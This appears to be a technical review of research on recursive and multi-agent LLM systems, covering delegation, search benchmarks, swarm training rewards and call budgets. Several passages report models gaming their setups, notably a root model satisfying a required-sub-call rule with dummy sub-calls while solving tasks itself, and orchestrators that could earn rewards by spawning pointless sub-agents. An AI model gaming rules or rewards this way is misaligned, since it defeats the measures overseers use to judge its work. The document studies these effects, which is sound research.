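Zhang and colleagues borrowed their 150-question design from *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025). That paper's agent opens a branch for each subtask and keeps only a short result when the branch ends. Before training, the agent opened about 3.5 branches per question and finished within its context limit 81% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that rate to 74% and almost doubled the main context, from 12,195 to 22,285 tokens. As with RAO, the reward for solving the whole task was not enough to teach good delegation. A modified method that encouraged focused branches reduced the main context to about 8,000 tokens, although the agent processed more than 100,000 in total.

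*LACUNA* (2026) tests a recursive agent that searches, reads, and then either answers or calls itself again. The agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly with DeepSeek-v4-flash, using 15.5 searches per question, and 26.2% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A high score was not the goal, and the paper notes that accuracy on this benchmark depends mostly on the search tool and the model. The gap between 27% and the RLM's 91% is therefore weak evidence about the two designs.

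Delegation has hurt performance on some other search tasks. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate, on questions about subjects such as GDP, books and Nobel prizes. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and time period, the agent that could delegate did worse in 22 and better in 7. GPT-5 had the largest losses. On GDP questions about the period after its training data ended, its accuracy was 89% as a single agent, 43% when it could delegate, and 35% when it had to.

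### What 1,000 documents leave out

In the RLM test, about one document in 160 is an evidence document for the question, compared with one in 16,000 in the full corpus. If Zhang and colleagues drew the other documents evenly from the whole corpus, each set of 1,000 also contains, on average, fewer than one of the 76 distractors collected for its question. The rest belong to other questions and are unlikely to distract the agent, as with an article about bread making when the agent is looking for a Filipino stew.

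The RLM's 91.3% therefore can't be compared with GPT-5's 70.1% on the full corpus. The agents in that test also saw only the first 512 tokens of each search result. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Searching every document with code also gets harder as the corpus grows. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) introduced agents that search the BrowseComp-Plus corpus with terminal commands, without an index. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) tested this approach on all 100,195 documents and allowed 300 model calls and an hour and a half per question, because scanning the full corpus is slow. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the benchmark with 553 million documents and 400 billion tokens, well over a terabyte of text. An RLM on an ordinary computer couldn't hold that much text in a variable, so it would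 need a search engine as a tool.

Because the answer is always among the 1,000 documents, agents also never have to conclude that it's missing. They lose nothing by guessing, and if they keep searching, they will eventually run out of documents. The original benchmark asks agents how confident they are in each answer, which would expose some of the guessing, but Zhang and colleagues report only whether the answers were correct. They don't use the document labels either, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5 missed the right documents or misread them on the 13 questions it got wrong at depth 1.

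## Questions that need the open web: DeepDive and BrowseComp

In the BrowseComp-Plus tests, the answer was always somewhere in the documents. An agent on the open web has no such guarantee and can always run another search, so it has to decide when it has enough evidence and when to give up. If it can delegate, it also has to decide which searches to hand over. Delegating saves time only if the searches can run in parallel, because the extra agents mostly wait when each search needs the result of the one before.

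### Questions from walks over a graph

*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates questions in which each search depends on the last. It builds them from knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities such as people, places and works, with links between related ones. A program starts at one entity and follows five to nine links. At each step it considers only entities with four to eight outgoing links, because those with more tend to be famous and easy to guess, and those with fewer offer too few ways to continue. A language model picks the candidate that best fits the path so far. The answer to the question is a fact about the last entity, such as a date of birth.

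Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each path into a question and made the clues less specific, for example by replacing an exact date with a range. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4o with basic search tools on every question four times and kept only the questions it failed every time. That is a weak filter by 2026 standards, since GPT-4o with browsing tools answered only 1.9% of BrowseComp.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, quotes one of the questions in *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*. It asks for the birth date of a doctor who also writes history, and the answer is March 28, 1959. The article doesn't give the steps in between, but the clues fit this chain:

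1. An official body recommended founding a university in a coastal West African city. This is the University of Lagos, in Nigeria.
2. One of its engineers had a nickname taken from the area around the campus. This is Ayodele Awojobi, the "Akoka Giant".
3. Awojobi criticized a period of elected government modelled on the American system, which was Nigeria's Second Republic.
4. The president elected in that period, Shehu Shagari, started a farming programme called the Green Revolution.
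5. The army overthrew Shagari on December 31, 1983.
6. A heart specialist who documented Nigeria's coups, Nowamagbe Omoigui, wrote an account of this one.

An agent can't look up the university's engineers before it has identified the university, but it could skip most of the chain by starting with a search for a heart specialist who writes about West African coups. The question is therefore less sequential than the walk that produced it, and a good searcher will try the most unusual clue first.

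Blurring can also leave a question with more than one answer. Gandhi and colleagues quote a DeepDive question about a legend in which a woman on a mountain sets a sultan impossible conditions for marriage. It asks when the film of the legend came out, and the expected answer is 1962. The legend is almost certainly Puteri Gunung Ledang, which also became a well-known Malaysian film in 2004.

### RAO on 50 questions

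Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on DeepDive twice, once as a single agent and once as a recursive agent that could delegate down to depth 4. They tested both on 50 questions neither had seen. The steps, times and tokens below are averages over the questions both agents solved.

| | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 24% | 40% |
| Steps | 5.2 | 121.2 |
| Seconds | 13.3 | 233.0 |
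| Tokens | 19,900 | 561,400 |

The recursive agent solved 20 questions and the single agent solved 12. If the two scores were independent, that gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, so the recursive agent is probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

On questions that the single agent could also solve, the recursive agent took about 18 times as long and used 28 times as many tokens. Caching wouldn't lower the token ratio, because even without counting reread text, the recursive agent processed about 36 times as many tokens.

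In the crafting game, the same method produced a faster agent because most sub-agents ran in parallel. On DeepDive, only 1.6% of delegations did. The instructions explained how to start several sub-agents at once, but an agent following a chain of clues can rarely look up two things at the same time.

The recursive agent's trees reached an average maximum depth of 2.9 on questions that both agents solved and 4 on questions that only the recursive agent solved. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the recursive agent puts more computation into harder questions. Since 4 was the limit, every run in the second group went as deep as the harness allowed. This is consistent with each agent resolving a clue or two and passing the rest of the chain down, but it is unclear whether a higher limit would have helped.

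### Delegation or more searching?

The recursive agent might lead only because it does far more work. Gandhi and colleagues tested this on the crafting game and Oolong-Real by giving the single agent repeated attempts, but they didn't do so on DeepDive.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest how much repeated attempts might help. Their agent, DeepDive-32B, which searches without delegating, got 12.0% of 266 BrowseComp questions right with one attempt. With eight attempts, taking the most common answer raised this to 18.8%, and taking the answer from the attempt with the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8%. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 37.6% of the questions. Choosing the answer with the fewest tool calls gained almost 13 points for about eight times the work, while RAO gained 16 points for 28 times the tokens. The models and questions differ, so this isn't a direct comparison,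 but repeated attempts look like a serious alternative to delegation.

The single agent's context window, which held 40,000 tokens in training, may explain why it took only 5.2 steps on the questions it solved. It may have searched longer on the others. The step limit wasn't the cause, since it was 100 in training and 20,000 in the test. According to Prime Intellect, opening a single web page can return tens of thousands of tokens, so an agent could fill its window after a page or two and have little chance to learn a long search. A recursive agent can leave each page in a sub-agent's context and keep only the finding.

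Training doesn't always produce short searches. DeepDive-32B, which had a context window of 51,200 tokens during reinforcement learning, made about 36 tool calls per BrowseComp question after training. It was a much larger model, and it had first learned to imitate successful searches by Claude Sonnet 4. A single 4-billion-parameter agent that had also begun by imitating such searches would be a better baseline for RAO than the one Gandhi and colleagues trained.

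### A root that can't search

Prime Intellect tested delegation on 50 DeepDive questions without any training. In its version of the recursive language model, only the sub-agents can search and open pages, and they can't start sub-agents of their own. The root can send them a batch of requests in parallel. Prime Intellect compared this setup with an ordinary agent that used the search tools itself.

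It also tried adding tips to the root's prompt. The tips were to split the question into smaller tasks that sub-agents could investigate independently, send them out in parallel, compare the findings, and repeat if anything was missing.

The results varied by model. GPT-5-mini did worse as a recursive model than as an ordinary agent, but slightly better with the tips. For GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, the recursive setup almost doubled the ordinary agent's score. With the tips, GLM 4.6 stopped using sub-agents, although the tips were meant to encourage their use, and its score fell to just over half the ordinary agent's. The smaller GLM 4.5 Air did worse as a recursive model even though it delegated often.

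Prime Intellect takes the failures as a sign that models need training with this setup. RAO's results support that view, but the tips may also have been poor advice for these questions, since the links in the Lagos chain can't all be researched independently. A root that sent out all six clues at once would get useful reports on the university and the heart specialist, but little on a president whose country it hadn't yet identified. With only 50 questions per setting, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

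The effect on tokens was more consistent. With GPT-5-mini, the root's own context became much shorter because the web pages stayed with the sub-agents, while total tokens and running time went up. Prime Intellect also reports main model token efficiency, which is the score divided by the number of tokens in the root's context. This rose sharply on DeepDive. It is a fair measure of how much room the root has left for a longer task, but it doesn't measure total cost because it leaves out everything the sub-agents read and write.

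### Searches that can run side by side

If a user asks for the founding year and student numbers of 60 universities, agents can work in parallel because no lookup depends on another. If each university takes a minute, one agent needs an hour and ten agents need six minutes. Extra agents don't speed up a chain of six one-minute searches, because each search needs the result of the one before it.

Independent searches are also much safer to delegate to sub-agents than chained ones, because an error in one doesn't affect the others. If each of six links in a chain is right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right only 53% of the time, unless the agent notices that a later clue doesn't fit and goes back. With 60 separate lookups at the same accuracy, about 54 entries in the table are right.

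Real questions often mix the two, so Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSwarm*, built a recursive system that treats them differently. Whenever an agent delegates, it gives the child a goal and one of four search modes. An "atom" child looks up one fact itself. A "deep" child works through clues in sequence, with one agent proposing candidates and another checking them. A "wide" child splits a list among parallel agents, each of which may use any of the modes. An "entity_collect" child handles a list whose members are still unknown. Several agents search for members from different directions, and the system merges and checks the results.

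Two further steps are meant to prevent wasted delegation. Before splitting a wide task, a probing agent checks how the information is organized on the web, because a single page may already hold the whole table. The system then runs a few of the children first and passes what they learned about good sources and failed queries to the rest. This reduces parallelism a little, since most children have to wait for the first few, but it also means fewer repeated mistakes. Song and colleagues report that WebSwarm beat both single agents and other multi-agent systems on four benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus and WideSearch, a test of collecting structured information about many items.

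### How Kimi K2.5 learned to run a swarm

Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to divide up research itself. The main agent, which *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the orchestrator, can create sub-agents, give each a role and a task, and run them in parallel. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. The sub-agents can't create sub-agents of their own, so the tree has depth 1.

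Training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other tool result. This avoids the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a result, which RAO handles by scoring every agent in the tree. Freezing the sub-agents is simpler and more stable, but they never adapt to this orchestrator.

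The orchestrator's reward is

R = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the final result. The term r_parallel rewards starting sub-agents, because an orchestrator early in training tends to do everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. The orchestrator could earn this reward by starting sub-agents for no purpose, so r_finish rewards the share of sub-agents that complete their tasks. The weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so in the end only the result counts.

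Gandhi and colleagues ran a version of RAO that rewarded the number of successful sub-agents instead of their success rate. The number of sub-agents grew out of control, and success on the agents' actual tasks collapsed after about 40 updates.

The Kimi Team limits runs by critical steps, a measure of how long the user has to wait. A run consists of stages, and in each stage *t* the main agent acts and may start a group of sub-agents:

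critical steps = Σₜ (main agent's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest sub-agent in stage t)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps, and then one step to write the answer. The agents take 64 steps in total, of which 42 are critical. If the orchestrator splits the longest task into two halves of 20 steps, the critical steps fall to 22 and the total stays at 64, so a limit on critical steps encourages an even division of work. But if the orchestrator also starts 50 pointless sub-agents of five steps each, the total rises by 250 and the critical steps don't change, so the limit controls waiting time but not cost.

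Running many agents at once doesn't guarantee a short wait either. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at the same time. Gemini 3 Flash ran fewer but saved the most time relative to doing the same work in sequence. The time saved depended on how the main agent arranged the work.

Moonshot has since raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in Kimi K2.6, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. The survey notes that the full details of the training algorithm aren't public, so other groups can't easily repeat the training.

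### What the swarm added

The Kimi Team's results from February 2026 were as follows. BrowseComp scores are the percentage of correct answers, and WideSearch scores are F1 over the items collected.

| Test | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

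The Kimi Team presents the BrowseComp result as a gain of 17.8 points over the single agent. That looks much less impressive next to the middle column, where context management alone raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, four fifths as much. In the plain test, a run that outgrew the model's window of 256,000 tokens counted as a failure. With context management, the agent discarded its accumulated history and continued. Claude Opus 4.5 gained even more from context management, going from 37.0 to 57.8.

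The remaining 3.5 points are probably not due to chance on a test with 1,266 questions, but they may not come from better organization. The main agent could take up to 15 steps, and each sub-agent could take up to 100. The Kimi Team shows that the swarm beat the single agent with context management in fewer critical steps, so it was faster. But the count of critical steps leaves out most parallel work, so this doesn't show that the swarm used less computation overall.

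On WideSearch, the single agent had no context management, so some of the swarm's 6.3-point gain may come from context management too. The time savings are more convincing. The swarm needed a third of the single agent's time to reach the lowest target score and less than a quarter to reach the highest, as one would expect when the items are independent. The swarm also gained a lot on the in-house test, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward splitting work up.

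The swarm scored 78.4%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro at 77.9%. In Lu and colleagues' comparison from September 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research led with 51.5%. Scores on this benchmark become outdated quickly, and developers have since replaced the models behind the February 2026 scores.

### Claude Code's /deep-research

The orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 decides during the run what to delegate. Claude Code's built-in research command, `/deep-research`, instead follows a fixed script. Anthropic says the script sends agents to search the web from several angles, fetches the sources they find, checks the claims against one another, and writes a report with citations. It runs only when the user asks.

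This order suits a broad question better than a chained question like the one about Lagos, because searches from several angles can start before any has returned results. For a chained question, a later agent would have to notice the newly found name and start a new search.

The report leaves out claims that failed the cross-check. If the agents couldn't check a claim, for example because of a rate limit or a service error, the report lists it as unverified rather than refuted.

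That distinction takes some care in code. In Claude Code's workflow scripts, an agent that hits an unrecoverable error returns an empty value, `null`. A script that keeps a claim only when a checker answers yes would treat this as a no, so a brief outage could remove true claims from the report. Scripts also commonly filter out empty values, as Anthropic's sample script does, but doing this with checkers' verdicts would hide that some checks never happened. When nobody has checked a claim, the only honest option is to list it as unverified and let the reader decide.

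### When agents stop searching

A long search can be a sign of persistence or confusion. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* tries to distinguish the two by examining how six single agents, each with the same tools, search for answers to all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Agent | Correct | Median searches | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 9.8% |
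| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

The most accurate agent made the fewest searches, and the least accurate made the most. Accuracy closely tracked the share of the evidence documents that an agent had found by its 25th search (a correlation of 0.99, though across only six agents). It was almost unrelated to how much text the agent had accumulated.

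In most runs, the agent found no new evidence after its early searches. Successful runs stopped soon afterwards, while failing runs went on much longer without finding the evidence they had missed. Liu and colleagues, who ran the study, estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, and a limit of 40 at least 97%. These are upper estimates, because they assume that an agent stopped early would still give the same answer. The researchers also ran BrowseComp on the open web and again found only a weak link between the amount of searching and answer quality.

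Extra searches can still help. Agents search longer when they are stuck, so long searches and wrong answers go together even if each search helps a little. DeepDive-32B's score on BrowseComp rose steadily as Lu and colleagues raised its limit on tool calls. The same agent was more accurate on attempts where it stopped sooner, which is why choosing the attempt with the fewest calls worked so well.

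To discourage repetition during training, Lu and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward based on how many words an agent's queries shared. This cut tool calls by about 14% and raised accuracy by about 20% late in training. They still describe the finished agent as prone to "over-search", which they blame on training it mainly on hard questions.

Some agents give up too early instead. *SciExplore* (2026) describes one that had to find mutations in a particular gene linked to amyloid deposits in the brain. The agent ran one sensible search, saw no direct match on the first page of results, and concluded that no such evidence existed. It could have looked up the condition in a genetics catalogue and then checked the gene. If a child agent returns only "no evidence found", its parent can't tell whether the child searched thoroughly or ran a single query, unless it also asks what the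 child tried.

Agents also fail after finding the right page. In five of the six agents that Liu and colleagues studied, 52% to 64% of errors came from runs that never found a document containing the answer. The other errors came from runs that found one but still got the question wrong or ran out of room before answering. For the sixth agent, Kimi K2.6, runs of this second kind caused a slight majority of errors. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) similarly traces many failures to how agents commit to findings, verify them, combine them and write the final answer. More sub-agents running more searches would do little to prevent such errors, and might add to them by giving the parent more reports to combine.

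### Do the gains survive equal budgets?

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies that compared multi-agent systems with single agents. Many such comparisons give the single agent one attempt and the group many calls. The group beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but its lead disappeared in 53 of them when the single agent could also make several attempts and combine them, usually by a vote.

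One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt got 67.0% right, and a simple vote among five agents that hadn't seen each other's answers got 74.7%. When the same five agents read each other's answers and revised their own, they got 71.5%. Discussion therefore lowered the group's score by 3.2 points, though it was still 4.5 points above a single attempt.

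A fair comparison needs more attempts than one might think, because agents that talk also have to read. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the discussion uses as many tokens as

K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

separate attempts, where *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that the answer takes up. Five agents talking for two rounds make ten calls. With *r* at one half, they use the tokens of 20 attempts.

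*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that single agents did as well as multi-agent systems or better on questions that need several linked steps of reasoning, when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. This held in three families of models. The paper attributes the result to handovers between agents, each of which can lose information but can't add any.

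Most of this evidence concerns reasoning over text that every agent already has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that in this case messages between agents can't add information, but the proof excludes outside tools. Research agents use outside tools, and two of them may find different pages, so sending them out can add information. However, a single agent with the same number of searches might have found both pages.

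A single agent might not use those searches, though. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions from data. A group with a planner made 4 to 16 times as many calls as GPT-5.5 on its own. To see if the extra calls explained the group's better results, the study forced the single agent to look at the data before answering. The agent looked once and then repeated the answer it already had. On one test, 5% of these forced runs used the web, compared with 98% of the group's runs.

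The group did better because a planner asked for specific evidence and other agents had to return it, but this helped only where the single agent wasn't already investigating. RAO's single agent may well not have been, since it solved its DeepDive questions in about five steps and had thousands more available. DeepDive-32B made 36 tool calls, so it probably was already investigating, and delegation would add less to an agent like that.

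## One budget for every call: Meta's comparison of ways to control a run

Unlike a limit on depth or steps, a shared budget stops a loop that makes thousands of sub-calls. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta (2026) needed such a budget to compare several kinds of agent, including the RLM. The RLM's reference software had no limit on calls, so they added one. Each time a run used another tenth of its budget, the harness showed the root how many calls it had made and how many remained. At nine tenths, it told the root to submit its best answer.

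### Dummy sub-calls

An RLM can compute in its REPL as well as call models, but the budget counted only model calls, so the RLM could do far more work than its call count reflected. On the reasoning problems in the comparison, the root often solved the task by writing Python instead of dividing it among sub-calls. Dahal and colleagues thought this unfair, since their own agents couldn't run code on those problems.

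They first required every block of code to call a sub-model, and the harness rejected any block that didn't. The root model met the requirement with dummy sub-calls and kept solving the task itself in the same code.

The number of calls can therefore understate or overstate the work that went into an answer. It omits the work of a program that checks a million cases, but includes a sub-call whose answer is never used. A cap of 100 calls is still useful because it keeps a run from paying for thousands, whatever the calls are for. A run can easily meet a minimum without delegating anything. Testing whether delegation contributed to an answer would require changing what the sub-calls return and seeing whether the answer changes.

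The unit a budget is measured in also affects how an agent should work. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes two sets of instructions for agents that operate apps through code. When the budget limits steps, the agent should pack several app requests into one block of code, because a block counts as one step however much it does. When the budget limits requests, packing saves nothing, and code that makes no requests doesn't count against the budget.

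Dahal and colleagues eventually replaced the REPL with a restricted workspace. The root could still cut up text, store results and call models, but the harness rejected loops, arithmetic, `if` statements and new functions. This made the number of calls a better measure of work, but without loops the root had to write out nearly every call, as in the older designs that RLMs were meant to improve on. Opus 4.8 kept trying to compute in the restricted workspace on LongCoT-mini, so for that one combination the paper reports a run with full Python.

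### Assess, propose, evaluate, dispatch

The design that Dahal and colleagues propose separates deciding what to do from doing it. Workers do the task, and a controller decides what they work on. A worker is a single model call on the reasoning problems and a coding agent on the programming tasks. The harness stores every worker's output in a memory that the controller can search by title. Each cycle has four stages:

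1. **Assess.** The controller reads the new outputs and updates a short written account of the run. It might note that a proof looks sound except for one unproved lemma.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next steps, such as proving the lemma, checking the main argument or trying a different proof. The harness doesn't show the remaining budget at this stage, so that expensive ideas get onto the list.
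3. **Evaluate.** The controller now sees the budget, judges whether each step is worth its cost, and chooses what to do and how many workers to use. It can also decide to stop. This is a judgement in words, with ratings of high, medium or low value.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the workers' instructions and picks which stored outputs each of them will see. If it has decided to stop, it submits a stored output as the answer.

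The controller can't write an answer itself, and the workers have no tool for starting other workers, so the tree has depth 1.

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a Direct Control Agent with the same workers but no stages. A single model call chooses each action after reading the whole history of the run.

### A run with 100 calls

If *b(t)* is the budget at the start of cycle *t*, and the controller and workers make *c(t)* and *w(t)* calls in that cycle, then

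b(t+1) = b(t) − c(t) − w(t)

Calls by parallel workers all count. A cycle costs at least four controller calls, one per stage, and more if a stage pauses to read stored work. A run on a mathematical proof might go like this:

| Cycle | Work | Controller calls | Worker calls | Calls left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six workers try different proofs | 4 | 6 | 90 |
| 2 | Three try to prove a missing lemma | 5 | 3 | 82 |
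| 3 | One writes out the full proof, two check the lemma | 4 | 3 | 75 |
| 4 | None, the controller submits the full proof | 4 | 0 | 71 |

The run uses 29 calls, 17 of them for the controller. Larger batches reduce the controller's share. With one worker per cycle, 100 calls allow 20 cycles and 20 worker calls. With 16 workers per cycle, they allow 80 worker calls but only five cycles, which leaves fewer chances to change the plan. Direct control needs one call per decision, so with 100 calls it could alternate between deciding and working 50 times.

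The harness enforces the budget only between cycles. Workers that are already running can finish, so a run can end slightly over its allowance.

### What the staged controller added

The main comparison allowed 100 calls per problem on three reasoning benchmarks: IMO ProofBench-Advanced (30 olympiad-style proofs), ARC-AGI-2 (120 visual puzzles) and LongCoT-mini (507 problems). It allowed 1,200 on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program after seeing only its documentation and behaviour. Scores are percentages.

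| Model and method | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, RLM | 73.3 | 76.7 | 46.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct control | 82.7 | 77.5 | 53.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, staged control | 91.3 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5, RLM | 86.2 | 73.3 | 63.3 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, direct control | 93.3 | 75.8 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5, staged control | 94.6 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 71.5 |
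| Opus 4.8, RLM | 68.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 (full Python) | not tested |
| Opus 4.8, direct control | 78.0 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8, staged control | 80.2 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

Staged control beat direct control in all 12 pairs, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. On the three reasoning benchmarks, much of the gain came from Gemini. The other two models gained an average of 1.8 points on the proofs, 3.0 on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.8 on LongCoT-mini. Many of the individual differences are too small to mean much (GPT-5.5's gain on ARC-AGI-2 is four puzzles), but it's unlikely that all 12 would favour the same method by chance.

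The 7.8-point gain for GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench is harder to interpret because staged control used roughly five times as many calls as direct control. Both were allowed 1,200 calls, but direct control stopped after about 18% of them, while staged control used around 90% or more. Opus 4.8 provides some evidence that longer runs alone aren't enough. Under direct control, its calls rose from 376 to 768 as its allowance grew, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

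Codex, also on GPT-5.5, scored 58.0%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 65.5%. Both had to do all their work through one outside tool, which isn't how users normally run them.

Staged control did worse than direct control when budgets were small. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% under staged control and 62.7% under direct control. GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse under staged control. Dahal and colleagues think the overhead of control takes time to produce a benefit. They also changed three things at once (the stages, the summary that replaces the full history, and the searchable memory), so the results don't show which of them matters.

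The RLM scored below direct control in all nine comparisons, but this is weak evidence about RLMs as Zhang and colleagues designed them. Eight of the nine scores come from the workspace without loops. The problems are also mostly short, so keeping the prompt in a variable helps little. With full Python, detailed hints and no 100-call limit, the older GPT-5.2 scored 65.6% on LongCoT-mini in Zhang and colleagues' tests, slightly more than GPT-5.5 scored with staged control.

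### Equal calls, unequal costs

Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about tokens or running time, and 100 calls can use very different numbers of tokens. Gandhi and colleagues point out that an agent's token use grows with the square of the number of steps, because it rereads its history. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, one agent that takes 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens in total, while ten agents that take ten steps each read a combined 550,000. Caching reduces the difference in price. In Meta's tests, the history under direct control passed a million characters in the longest proof runs. The staged controller kept a running account of between thousands and tens of thousands of characters, although the controller also had to read stored outputs.

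Running time depends on how many calls run in parallel, and prices differ between models. In the coding system that *ZEBRA* (2026) studies, a call in the review phase costs about 17 times as much as a call in the other phases. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, ran three agent frameworks with limits on steps or turns, and all three exceeded a spending cap in every one of 30 runs.

A budget can count tokens or money, but the harness learns how much a call used only after it returns. In one test in *Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness stopped it. Khan's software avoids this by reserving a cautious estimate before each call and returning the unused part afterwards. Its default estimate was four to six times what calls actually used, so it can refuse calls that would have fit within the budget.

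### When is another call worth making?

*Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) applies an older idea from decision theory, that more computation is worth its cost only if it can change the outcome. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) gives the value of stopping with an answer as

u = y − λC

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *C* is the number of tokens used and λ is the price of a token. Another call is therefore worth making if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than its price. If a call costs 5% of what a correct answer is worth, raising the probability from 50% to 60% justifies it, but raising it from 90% to 93% doesn't. This rule looks only one call ahead. Proving a lemma may do nothing for the answer until a second call uses it, so the two calls have to be valued together.

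An extra call can also make an answer worse. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, staged control did worse than direct control, and in the runs that Dahal and colleagues sampled, extra checking seemed to overturn answers that were already correct. To stop at the right time, a controller has to recognize a good answer. On the proofs, the confidence that Gemini's workers reported ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one only 55% of the time, close to chance. The controller's own verdicts did so 88% of the time.

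Agents are often poor at such decisions. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stop searching even after judging their own results useless, and tested a harness that stops them after five such judgements in a row. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to keep predicting how much more budget they would need. Agents that did well at the tasks didn't necessarily predict well (the correlation was about 0.35), though training improved their predictions.

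Telling an agent its budget may not help. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* by giving a small open model programs to repair. A cap that allowed about two attempts lowered the model's success rate from 73.5% to 53.5% and the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. The model solved 57.9% of tasks when the prompt stated the cap, compared with 60.7% when the prompt contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. A running countdown didn't help either. Two attempts leave little to plan, however, so a stronger model with 1,200 calls might make better use of the information.

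### Dividing an allowance in a tree

When agents delegate, somebody also has to decide how many calls each child may make. Suppose a root agent has 100 calls and four subtasks. It uses 5 calls for planning and is meant to keep 15 for combining the results, which leaves 80 for the subtasks. Three of them need 12 calls each. The fourth runs first and needs 90, because its agent makes nine calls itself and starts nine sub-agents that make nine each.

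| Rule | Calls for the first child | Calls for the other three together | Unused by the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 90 of 90 | 5 of 36 | 0 |
| Fixed shares of 20 | 20 of 90 | 36 of 36 | 24 |
| Shares of 20, unused calls returned | 44 of 90 | 36 of 36 | 0 |

With a common pool, the first child leaves too few calls for any of the others to finish, and the root has none left to combine the results. The total stays within 100 calls, but three of the four subtasks fail because their children started later. The root could keep its 15 calls out of the pool, but that wouldn't protect the other children.

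Fixed shares protect them, but 24 calls go unused even though the first child runs out. The shares also shrink quickly in a deep tree. If every agent keeps a fifth of its allowance and divides the rest equally among four children, each child gets 20 calls at depth 1, 4 at depth 2 and less than one at depth 3.

Returning unused calls gives the first child 24 more, provided it can wait for the others to finish. *Agent Contracts* recommends returning them and keeping a reserve of 10% to 15%. It also suggests giving harder subtasks larger shares, but this depends on the kind of forecast that Lin and colleagues found agents often get wrong.

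Any of these rules can keep a whole tree within its budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the tree stays within budget if each agent's usage plus its children's budgets does not exceed that agent's budget. *L3M*, an agent harness described in 2026, applies this to loans of model calls. It rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left and returns a child's loan when the child retires.

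The bookkeeping can still fail when agents run at the same time. Khan gave three parallel children a shared budget of 60 units, and each needed one call that used 23. In all 30 trials, all three children checked the budget before any had recorded its use, so they all ran and used 69 units in total. When the software instead reserved 31 units before each call, it admitted one child and refused the other two. The first child left 37 units, enough to admit a second, but the software had refused the others instead of making them wait. Splitting the budget equally gave each child 20 units, too few to start. With a budget of 100, each child got 33 and all three finished.

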